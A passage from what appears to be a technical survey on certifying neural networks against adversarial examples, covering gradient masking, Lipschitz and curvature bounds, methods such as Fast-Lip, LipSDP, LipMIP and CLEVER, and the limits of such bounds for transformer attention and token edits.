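The top row corresponds to defensive distillation, since dividing the scores by 0.01 multiplies them by 100. The safe distance estimated from the gradient at x is far too large. Bounding the gradient over the whole ball gives a valid radius, but it is about a hundred times too small.

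In the bottom row, the gradient at x is 42 times smaller than at T = 1, but the gap is 76 times smaller, so the classifier is no more robust. Finlay and Oberman call this a form of gradient masking, in which the gradient and the gap shrink together without improving robustness. They also state that their bound approaches zero at both very low and very high temperatures. This is correct for low temperatures, but at high ones the gap and the largest gradient shrink in proportion, so the bound approaches the true distance of 2/3.

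### Zero gradients without a defence

Saturation also occurs in networks trained without any defense against attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. For a small convolutional network, the loss gradient at the start of the attack was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles tested. For ResNet-20, a larger network, it was zero for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on the same task.

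The paper traced the zeros to rounding in the softmax and avoided them with a loss based on differences between scores. It would have been dangerous to trust these classifiers because an attack had failed, if it failed only because of rounding. In the paper's example of a close election, an attack that fooled the scanner 10% of the time was enough to reverse the result, because it turned some blank votes into votes for the losing candidate and invalidated some of the winner's votes.

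### Masked gradients that are large

Masked gradients are not always small. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained on different kinds of attack. One network learned from single-step attacks made by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 16/255. Another learned from projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with ε = 8/255, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The table gives the accuracy of both networks against attacks of radius 8/255.

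| Network | No attack | Single-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the single-step attack | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% |

The first network was more accurate under the single-step attack than without an attack, but it was always wrong under PGD. Gomes found that in networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply very close to the image in the direction of the gradient, then quickly fell. The gradient at x is then large, but a full step along it goes past the peak. The gradient's norm at x alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the gradient is masked.

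Gomes treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. One warning sign is a large gap between the results of single-step and multi-step attacks. Another is that gradient-free attacks do better than gradient-based ones. Accuracy should also fall as the attack radius grows, and reach zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

Plotting the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the inputs, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example, can also help detect masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that this plot and one other existing test would have given strong evidence of masking in that defence.

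Researchers still use such checks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026) compared PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except one classifier with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concluded that only this classifier masked its gradients. The test is better at detecting masking than at ruling it out. SPSA measured differences over steps of at most 0.001, so for max(0, 50(t − 0.1)) at t = 0 it would find a slope of zero, just as the gradient does.

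## Computing or estimating the largest gradient in the ball

A gradient bound over the whole ball covers steep stretches that the derivatives at x can miss, but it can be hard to compute. For a ReLU network, the obvious method is to list every linear piece that the ball touches, find the gradient on each and keep the largest norm, but there can be too many pieces to list. Each ReLU is either on or off, so 60 of them have 2⁶⁰ possible on/off patterns, or about 10¹⁸, and image classifiers usually have thousands of ReLUs or more.

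### Why no fast method is accurate for every network

A better algorithm probably can't avoid this problem in general. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. An algorithm that always computed it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

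Even approximating the largest gradient is hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves this for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, assuming a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^(1−c), where N is the length of the network's description and c is any positive constant. Any guarantee from a polynomial-time algorithm must therefore allow an error factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

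*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that, with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to estimate the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor. The argument builds on an earlier proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever outputs a positive number. If such a network has no constant terms, it outputs zero at the origin. Adding a ReLU after its output gives a new network that is flat everywhere if the original never outputs a positive number, and has a nonzero slope somewhere if it does. An estimate within any fixed factor of the true constant would have to be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would decide which case holds. The same paper proves that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for one hidden layer in every ℓp norm.

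*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that computing the largest gradient is hard even with a single input, where the perturbation ball is an interval. The proof starts from a list of conditions such as "a or not b" on n true-or-false variables. A deep ReLU network can fold the interval into 2ⁿ pieces, one for each way of setting the variables. The slope on each piece is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of conditions that the setting satisfies. Finding the steepest piece therefore means finding the setting that satisfies the most conditions, and it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer to within a factor smaller than 22/21, or about 5%. The folding needs many layers. With one input and one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one corner, so we could check every piece.

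Searching directly for the nearest adversarial example, without using the gradient, is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the smallest successful ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

These results concern worst-case networks of a given size. They do not rule out fast methods that give upper bounds that are always valid but sometimes far too large, or exact methods that are quick enough on small networks.

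### Multiplying the layer norms

Suppose that a network with two inputs and one hidden layer computes the margin

m(x) = A + B + C + D − 1.5

from four ReLU units:

A = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)
B = max(0, 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 9)
C = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1.15)
D = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁ − 1.15)

At (1, 1), A is 2 and the other units are 0, so the margin is 0.5. We want a gradient bound L for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around this input.

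The method that needs the least computation bounds how much each layer can enlarge a change and multiplies these bounds. If neither input changes by more than t, the value inside B changes by at most 6t, and the values inside the other units by at most 3t. The first layer's norm is therefore 6. The ReLUs don't enlarge any change, and adding four outputs can multiply it by 4. This gives L = 24 and a certified radius of 0.5/24, or about 0.021.

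Like any global constant, this bound is the same wherever the ball is. B's large weights determine the first layer's norm even though B is off near (1, 1). In a deep network, these overestimates multiply across layers. If each of ten layers stretches the relevant changes by only half its norm, the product of their norms is 1,024 times too large.

Wrong constants for the activation functions compound in the same way. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope never exceeds 1/4. For ten hidden layers of sigmoids, using 1 instead of 1/4 inflates the product by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

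The product can still be useful if engineers design the network for it. Luo and colleagues describe ways of making every weight matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves ℓ2 lengths. Each layer's constant is then 1, so the product is also 1 however many layers there are.

### Fixing the neurons that cannot switch

Fast-Lip, one of two methods that Weng and colleagues introduced, uses the fact that many ReLUs cannot switch between on and off inside a small ball. It first finds a range for the input to each ReLU. For a first-layer unit in an ℓ∞ ball, this range is the input's value at the centre plus or minus the radius times the ℓ1 norm of the unit's weights. Fast-Lip then uses the ranges to classify each neuron as always on, always off, or possibly switching within the ball.

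| Unit | Value at (1, 1) | Range in the ball | State | Gradient when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.7 to 2.3 | always on | (2, 1) |
| B | −3 | −3.6 to −2.4 | always off | (3, 3) |
| C | −0.15 | −0.45 to 0.15 | uncertain | (2, −1) |
| D | −0.15 | −0.45 to 0.15 | uncertain | (−1, 2) |

A always contributes (2, 1) to the gradient, and B contributes nothing. The first entry starts from A's 2. C can add 2 and D can subtract 1, so the entry lies between 1 and 4. The second entry starts from A's 1, and C can subtract 1 while D can add 2, so it lies between 0 and 3. The largest absolute values in these ranges are 4 and 3, which gives L = 4 + 3 = 7 and a certified radius of about 0.071.

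If we had treated all four units as uncertain, the entries could have reached 7 and 6, giving a bound of 13 and a radius of about 0.038. Fixing the two units that cannot switch nearly halves the bound.

In a deeper network, the ranges for later layers depend on the uncertain ReLUs before them. The second method from the same paper, Fast-Lin, handles these by trapping each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. If the value y inside it ranges from l to u, then

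u/(u − l) · y ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

For unit C, both lines have slope 0.25. Replacing every uncertain ReLU with its lines gives two linear functions, one always above the network's true output and one always below. A dual norm gives their extremes over the ball. Fast-Lip uses these ranges to find each neuron's state, then multiplies the weight matrices layer by layer, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every entry. The gap between the limits widens at each layer, and Fast-Lip treats some neurons as uncertain when they are not.

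The table gives average certified radii in the ℓ∞ norm for MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Fast-Lin can certify a radius without gradients, by checking that its linear lower bound on the margin stays positive. The last column gives the size of the perturbations that an attack found, which the exact radius cannot exceed.

| Layers | Product of norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
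| 2 | 0.00263 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 |

Fast-Lip's radius falls almost tenfold from two layers to four, while the size of the perturbations the attack needs stays about the same. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from looser bounds rather than weaker networks. An exact solver could find the true distance on networks with only 20 neurons per layer. That distance was about 2.9 times Fast-Lip's radius for two layers and 4.8 times for three.

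Fast-Lip sometimes certifies a larger radius than Fast-Lin. For ℓ1 perturbations of the two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, it certified an average radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, accounts for how neurons' effects combine. If the value inside a ReLU differs by v between two arbitrary inputs, the ReLU's output differs by some p between 0 and v, so p(v − p) is never negative. LipSDP adds a multiple of this quantity for each neuron to the squared difference in the network's output. It then uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation, to find the smallest constant for which some choice of multiples keeps the total below that constant times the squared distance between the inputs. The square root of this constant is a valid L.

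The function |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u) shows what this gains. Both layers have an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, although |u| never changes faster than u does. Let u change by v and let the two units' outputs change by p and q. Then

(p + q)² + 2p(v − p) + 2q(−v − q) = v² − (p − q − v)²

The second and third terms on the left are never negative and the right-hand side is at most v², so |p + q| ≤ |v|. This proves that the exact constant is 1. The product bound is larger because it doesn't account for the two units responding in opposite directions.

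Jordan and Dimakis note that LipSDP gives only global constants, and only for the ℓ2 norm. It therefore cannot use the fact that A is always on and B always off in the example. For an ℓ∞ ball, we would also have to multiply its constant by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for an MNIST digit.

### Exact integer programming

In the four-unit example, Fast-Lip's bound of 7 combines a first entry of 4, which requires C on and D off, with a second entry of 3, which requires C off and D on. No input can meet both conditions, so to find the exact answer we have to consider the on/off states of all the neurons together.

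| Uncertain units that are on | Gradient | ℓ1 norm | Possible in the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (2, 1) | 3 | yes |
| C | (4, 0) | 4 | yes |
| D | (1, 3) | 4 | yes |
| C and D | (3, 2) | 5 | no |

C and D are both on only if 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ both exceed 1.15. Adding the two conditions gives x₁ + x₂ > 2.3, but the sum never exceeds 2.2 in this ball. The largest gradient norm is therefore 4. The quotient 0.5/4 is 0.125, more than the ball's radius, so the certified radius is the full 0.1. (The margin first reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.167.)

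Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP does this for whole networks. It gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses linear inequalities to tie it to the sign of the ReLU's input. It then encodes backpropagation the same way, so one set of inequalities describes every input in the ball together with its gradient. A standard solver searches for the largest gradient norm, discarding groups of ReLU on/off patterns when it can prove that they are impossible or that their gradients are too small to matter. The search can take exponential time, but the solver maintains an upper bound throughout, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. A faster version, LipLP, lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1.

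An exact method must also handle the creases correctly. The function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is just x, but PyTorch computes its slope at 0 as 2, because it takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that such errors occur only for a set of weights with zero volume. For all other weights, the gradients that backpropagation can produce at a crease are exactly the members of the Clarke gradient.

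The exact answer let them measure how far off the other methods were. They tested small networks with three hidden layers. Some distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and the regions for these were ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. Others had ten inputs and were trained on synthetic data, with the whole unit cube as the region.

| Method | Result | Seconds, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
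| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% | +997% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 0.002 | +63% | +388% |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 | +39% | +362% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 20.6 | +114% | +39% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 | 0% | 0% |
| Largest gradient at random points | lower bound | 0.33 | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 | −37% | +28% |

The best upper bound depends on the region. Fast-Lip and LipLP do well in small balls, where many neurons cannot switch. In the unit cube, few neurons are likely to stay fixed, and LipSDP, which does not rely on fixed neurons, has by far the smallest error. Its conversion factor is also much smaller there, about 3.2 for ten inputs. The errors also grew as training went on.

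The digit networks had only 60 hidden neurons, and Jordan and Dimakis considered LipMIP unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. In 2018, Weng and colleagues handled networks with seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons, taking tens of seconds per image on a single processor core, and described this as the best result at the time. The linear-programming methods they compared against became infeasible at about 4,000 neurons. For networks trained without regard to certification, the sound methods therefore either work only on small networks or give loose bounds.

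### Estimating the maximum from samples

The last method in the table, CLEVER, works on much larger networks because it only needs ordinary gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced it to estimate the L in the certificate margin/L, in three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs from the ball, compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each, and record the largest. Repeat for many batches.
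2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these recorded maxima. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, says that the maxima of large batches tend to follow one of three families of distribution, if they settle into any pattern. The reverse Weibull is the family with a highest possible value.
3. Use that highest possible value, the endpoint of the fitted curve, as the estimate of L.

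The endpoint lies above every sampled maximum, so using it is meant to correct for the steepest points that the sampling missed. The correction was small on the digit networks, where the largest gradient at random points fell 42% short of the true constant and CLEVER's estimate fell 37% short. An L that is 37% too small makes the radius about 1.6 times as large as it should be, unless the cap limits it.

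Random sampling is a poor way to find a steep region in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the gradient is large only near one corner of an ℓ∞ ball, in a cube with half the ball's side length. With two inputs, a quarter of the samples would land there. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit, the fraction is 1/2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. An attacker who follows the gradient may reach that corner in a few steps, but no feasible number of random samples will. The fitted curve can't correct for this, because it is fitted only to gradients from the rest of the ball.

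CLEVER's scores have mostly looked sensible. On the smallest two-layer network that Weng and colleagues tested, the average score was 0.043, and the exact distance was 0.078. For the four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average score was 0.079, compared with 0.130 for the attack and 0.0026 for Fast-Lip. But these scores may have stayed below the true distance because two errors partly cancelled. Underestimating L makes the radius too large, while assuming that the margin falls at the steepest slope all the way makes it too small. The second error is not guaranteed to be larger in every case.

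### The staircase

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, by Ian Goodfellow, constructs a case in which the first error dominates completely. Take any fragile network g and round each pixel value up to the next of c evenly spaced levels before g receives it:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

With c = 255, the rounding barely changes a photograph, so g(h(x)) is about as easy to fool as g. But h is a step function, and every random sample lands on a flat part, where the gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore estimates the largest gradient as zero, as it would if the output were constant.

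CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function is not Lipschitz because it has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. This makes the function Lipschitz, and the probability of sampling a point on a ramp goes to zero as δ does.

The ramps must be extremely narrow for this to work on photographs. The paper illustrates the idea with δ = 1/5. At that width, in a photograph with 150,528 entries, about 30,000 would lie on a ramp at any random sample. Each ramp has slope 5, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient would be about the same as without the staircase. For none of about 200,000 samples to land on a ramp, δ would have to be below roughly 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The counterexample is still valid, since the theory allows any width, but 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent ramps that narrow, so they become jumps again.

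Goodfellow's second objection concerns finite precision. A computer rounds every number, so any function it evaluates is either constant or changes in jumps. Strictly speaking, then, no real network meets CLEVER's conditions. The sound methods' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but adding an allowance for the largest rounding error corrects their bounds. Rounding is more dangerous for CLEVER because it can make a gradient vanish entirely, as it does when a sigmoid saturates, and the user then sees a good score with no warning.

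### The reply

Weng and colleagues argued in CLEVER's defence that it uses scores, which avoids softmax saturation, and that it samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a region of masked gradients close to the original image. They added that CLEVER is meant for a network's own designers, who know whether the network begins with a staircase function.

For a known staircase, they used an attack technique that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had proposed. They applied h as usual to compute the output, but computed the gradient as if h left its input unchanged, which is nearly true. The result is the gradient of g at the rounded image.

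They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 random photographs and 204,800 gradients for each pair of photograph and rival class. One transformation reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, which makes a coarse step function, and the other was JPEG compression. The table gives the average scores, as ℓ2 distances, for three choices of rival class.

| | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
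|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The CLEVER scores fell by 19% to 28%, and all of them stayed below the attack's average distances. If the transformations had made CLEVER overestimate robustness, the scores would have risen sharply. The result answers the first objection well when the designer knows about the staircase and can remove it from the gradient.

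The score is still not a bound, even in that case. Reducing colours to 3 bits maps values from 0 to 31 to 0, and values from 32 to 63 to 32. Raising a pixel from 31 to 32 therefore changes g's input by 32 levels, but the substitute gradient is computed as if it changed by one. The score covers only g and leaves out the colour reduction that an attacker's input passes through first.

The answer to the finite-precision objection is weaker. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but Goodfellow was worried that backpropagation would fail silently. Using scores does not fix saturated units in the hidden layers. Goodfellow's point that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" still holds. A CLEVER score can help to compare ordinary networks, but a high score does not rule out an adversarial example within that distance. A second-order version,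 covered in a later section, also estimates its largest Hessian by sampling.

### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The methods described so far suit networks built from fixed weight matrices and simple activations. Language models are transformers, which represent a text as a list of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own vector. Their main component, self-attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The averaging weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens. These dot products multiply parts of the input by each other instead of by fixed weights, so the slope depends on how large the input is.

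Three tokens with one-number vectors t, s and −s are enough to show this. With all weight matrices equal to 1, the new value of the first token is

(t·e^(t²) + s·e^(ts) − s·e^(−ts)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ts) + e^(−ts))

At t = 0, its slope with respect to t is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. No constant bounds the slope for every s, so self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, as Kim and colleagues proved in 2021.

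A constant does exist if the vectors have a maximum length r. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, set out the known bounds. For one attention head and n tokens, Castin and colleagues proved in 2024 that the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²r⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where V is the matrix that produces the vectors to be averaged and A is the matrix inside the dot products. Doubling r roughly quadruples this bound, and so does making the text 16 times longer. Meyer and colleagues mention that the longest token vectors in BERT-base, a language model from 2018, have a length of about 30. With r = 30, n = 512 and both matrix norms equal to 1, the bound is about 70,000 for a single head in a single layer, and a model stacks many layers.

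Another bound does not grow with the length of the text, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖r²). If r = 1 and both matrix norms are 1, this bound is about 30, which is smaller than the first bound for texts longer than about 58 tokens. If r = 30 and the norms are still 1, the exponential factor is about 10⁷⁸².

The softmax cannot amplify a change in its input. Many papers gave it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the right value is 1/2 in every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, the constant is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row of the Jacobian. Row i sums to 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), where sᵢ is the i-th softmax probability, and this is at most 1/2. The Jacobian is symmetric, so the same limit holds for ℓ1, and a standard inequality extends it to the norms in between. The value cannot be lower, since the sum reaches 1/2 when sᵢ = 1/2. Nair also checked the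 constant on GPT-2, Qwen3-8B and a vision transformer.

This improvement halves one factor in a bound on attention, but the slope of the dot products inside the softmax is still unbounded. Some designs avoid this problem by rescaling the vectors before taking dot products. Nair tightened the bound for one such design, but it still contains a term that grows with the square of the number of tokens. Local bounds for transformers are therefore valid at any size, but bounds this large certify only very small radii.

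### Replacing a token is a jump

A good bound for a small ball may not describe the changes that matter in text. An edit replaces one token with another, which swaps one vector in the model's embedding table for another. Training fixed the distance between those vectors, so the edit can't be scaled down to fit inside the ball.

Suppose a model stores "good" at (1, 0), "great" at (0.9, 0.3) and "bad" at (−1, 0). An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 around "good" contains no other word, so a certificate of that radius doesn't cover any word substitution. The radius would have to be about 0.32 to include "great" and 2 to include "bad". Real vectors can be much further apart. Two vectors of length 30 at right angles are about 42 apart, and replacing four tokens with others that far away moves the whole input by about 85.

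The mean-value inequality does cover such a jump if L holds throughout a ball that contains both texts. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this type in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*. A transformer summarises the text so far in one vector and compares it with a vector for each possible next word. They show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities for two texts is at most twice the length of the longest word vector times the distance between the texts' summary vectors. If the longest word vector has length 30, the bound already reaches 1 when the summary vectors are 1/60 apart. To state the bound in terms of the original tokens, they also need a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the transformer, which exists only if the inputs have a maximum length.

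A ball large enough to contain real edits also contains infinitely many vectors that correspond to no word, and L has to bound the gradient norm at those vectors too. For a single replacement, it is easier to run the model on every possible case, which gives an exact answer without any gradient. A text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about a million single replacements, but about 475 billion double replacements. Inserting or deleting a token changes the number of vectors in the input, so the edited text lies in a different space from the original and no ball around the original contains it.

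## Robustness certificates from a gradient and a curvature bound

The gradient at the original input is often much smaller than the largest gradient in the ball. A certificate can use this smaller gradient and remain rigorous if it also uses a bound on the margin's curvature.

### Solving for the radius

Let m be the margin over one rival, g the dual norm of the margin's gradient at x, and M its curvature bound. By the Taylor bound, the margin falls by at most gr + Mr²/2 within a distance r, so the rival cannot win while

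m − gr − Mr²/2 > 0

The left-hand side falls as r grows, and it reaches zero at

r = (√(g² + 2Mm) − g)/M = 2m/(g + √(g² + 2Mm))

The second form also works for M = 0, where it gives m/g, the exact distance for a linear margin.

If m = g = M = 1, the certified radius is √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The cruder whole-ball bound L = g + Mr gives about 0.618, the positive solution of r(1 + r) = 1. Ignoring the curvature gives a radius of 1, which is too large for the function 1 − u − u²/2. This function has the stated margin, gradient norm and curvature at u = 0 and reaches zero at u = √3 − 1, so no formula that uses only m, g and M can certify a larger radius for these values.

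For tanh at x = 2, the slope alone gave a radius of 13.6. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77, and including this bound reduces the radius to 1.49. This certificate is valid because it is below the true distance of 2, and it improves on the 0.96 from the global Lipschitz constant.

When M is valid only inside a ball of radius R, the certified radius must again be capped at R. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) writes the capped radius as the smaller of R and m/(g + MR/2), then chooses the R that maximizes it. With m = g = M = 1, R = 1 gives a certified radius of 0.667, while the best choice, R = 0.732, gives 0.732, the same as the closed form.

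The gradient must be measured in the dual norm. Weng and colleagues state the closed form with the perturbation's own norm, although their proof uses the dual norm. This evident misprint doesn't affect their experiments, which use ℓ2, but for ℓ∞ perturbations it could make the certified radius far too large. For example, suppose the margin is a linear function that equals 1 at the input, and its gradient has 100 entries of 0.1. The margin reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, but the misprinted formula would give a certified radius of 10.

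### A certificate without the gradient term

An earlier section described arguments that dropped the remainder. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that a certificate published the same year by Walter and colleagues mistakenly dropped the gradient term instead. The certificate bounded the rise in a classifier's loss using only curvature terms, because it assumed that the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is zero at a training minimum. But training minimises the average loss, so the gradients for individual examples can be nonzero as long as they cancel out.

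Opazo's counterexample has one input variable and three training examples, all at x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, over 210 times what the published expression allows. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, that expression certifies a radius of 0.03, but the correct radius is about 0.0004.

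To fix this, we restore the gradient term and use a curvature bound that always holds for the last layer. Let D be the largest ℓ2 distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The second derivative of the cross-entropy loss in a direction u is the variance of u·w, where w is the weight vector of a class drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature bound M = D²/4 is valid everywhere. Substituting this M and the loss tolerance into the closed form gives the certified radius.

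Opazo also tested five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, perturbing the features that enter the last layer. For perturbations of 0.1% of the features' length, the missing gradient term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. The repaired bound held in every test. It was typically within 4% of the true rise for the smallest perturbations, but 38 times too large for perturbations of 1%. To turn the bound's feature-space radius into a radius for the image, we would still need a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers.

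### Bounding the Hessian of a whole network

The certificate is only as good as M, and computing the largest Hessian norm in a ball exactly is no easier than finding the largest gradient. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, start from an exact formula for the Hessian of a score at one input. Each hidden neuron contributes the product of

- the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's output;
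- the second derivative of its activation function;
- the matrix bbᵀ, where b is the gradient of the neuron's input with respect to the image.

The Hessian is the sum of these contributions over every neuron in every hidden layer. A neuron therefore adds curvature only if its activation function is curved at that input, the image affects the neuron, and the neuron affects the score.

Replacing each factor with an upper limit gives a bound that holds for all inputs. The activation function's second derivative is at most 0.77 in absolute value for tanh and 0.25 for softplus. Products of the norms of the layers' weight matrices limit the effect of the image on a layer, and products of the weights' absolute values limit the effect of a neuron on the score. To bound the margin instead, one class's output weights are subtracted from the other's before these limits are computed.

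The gradient b appears twice in bbᵀ, so the bound contains the square of the product of layer norms. If this product is ten times too large for some layer, that layer's contribution is a hundred times too large. The bound therefore loosens quickly as networks get deeper. For two-layer networks, there is a tighter version that accounts for the signs of the weights.

Entesari and colleagues build the bound one layer at a time. Suppose an inner function q feeds an outer function f. Write L for their ℓ2 Lipschitz constants and C for their curvature constants. Then the combined function has a curvature constant of at most

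L_f C_q + C_f L_q²

For functions of one variable, this is the chain rule for second derivatives. The slope of the combined function can change because q's slope changes, which gives the first term. It can also change because f receives a different input. A step in x moves that input by at most L_q times the size of the step, and the resulting change in f's slope is multiplied by q's slope, which contributes at most another factor of L_q.

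Applying the rule repeatedly gives a curvature bound that depends strongly on the layers' Lipschitz constants. For ten layers whose Lipschitz and curvature constants are all 1, the bound is 10. If the Lipschitz constants are 2 instead, the bound is 523,776.

This rule covers convolutional and residual layers, and it doesn't require second derivatives. For example, the ELU activation (z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z) has no second derivative at zero. Its slope is still continuous there, and its curvature constant is 1.

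Convolutional layers require bounds on the norms of very large matrices. The first layer of a common ImageNet network corresponds to a matrix with 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) bounds such a layer's norm using four much smaller rearrangements of its weights. On ResNet-18, the bound was at most about 1.8 times the exact norm and usually took about 0.03 seconds to compute.

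The method does not apply to standard ReLU networks in general because no finite M holds on a ball that contains a crease. On a ball with no crease, M = 0 and the certified radius is m/g, capped at the radius of the ball. For two-layer ReLU networks, the 2020 paper avoids the problem by certifying a quadratic lower bound on the margin instead.

### When curvature gives the larger radius

A Lipschitz constant L certifies a radius of m/L. The curvature certificate is at least as large if the Taylor bound at that distance does not exceed the margin, which works out as

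M ≤ 2L(L − g)/m

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives the equivalent condition for a fixed radius, r ≤ 2(L − g)/M. The curvature bound is most useful when the gradient at x is well below L and the radius is small. A large margin makes the condition harder to meet because the certificate must cover a longer distance, and the curvature term grows faster with distance than the linear term.

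The table uses m = 1, g = 1 and L = 2, so the Lipschitz constant alone certifies a radius of 0.5. The last column uses the combined bound from the section on the Taylor remainder.

| M | Curvature certificate | Lipschitz certificate | Both constants combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.5 | 0.732 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.358 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

At M = 4 the two certificates are equal, as the condition predicts, but combining the constants still increases the radius by an eighth.

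### Results on handwritten digits

Singla and Feizi find their radius by optimisation instead of using the closed form. For a multiplier η, they minimise

½‖x′ − x‖² + η m(x′)

over all inputs x′, where m(x′) is the margin at x′. On the decision boundary the margin is zero, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Minimising a neural network's margin is usually hard, but the squared distance curves upwards at a rate of 1 in every direction. If ηM is below 1, this outweighs any downward curvature of the margin, and the whole expression is convex and easy to minimise.

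The best η gives a radius at least as large as the closed form, because the minimisation uses the network's actual margin. If the minimising input lies on the decision boundary, it is the closest adversarial example and the certificate is exact. After training with a penalty on the curvature bound, this happened for 44% of MNIST digits on a two-layer network and 20% on a four-layer one. Without the penalty, it happened for 2.2% and 0.01%, respectively.

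The penalty also had a large effect on the certified radius. The next table gives average ℓ2 radii for 150 correctly classified digits, on sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. The CROWN method puts simple upper and lower bounds on each activation function, as Fast-Lin does for ReLUs.

| Layers | CROWN, no penalty | Curvature, no penalty | CROWN, with penalty | Curvature, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
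| 2 | 0.284 | 0.485 | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.069 | 0.398 | 1.078 |
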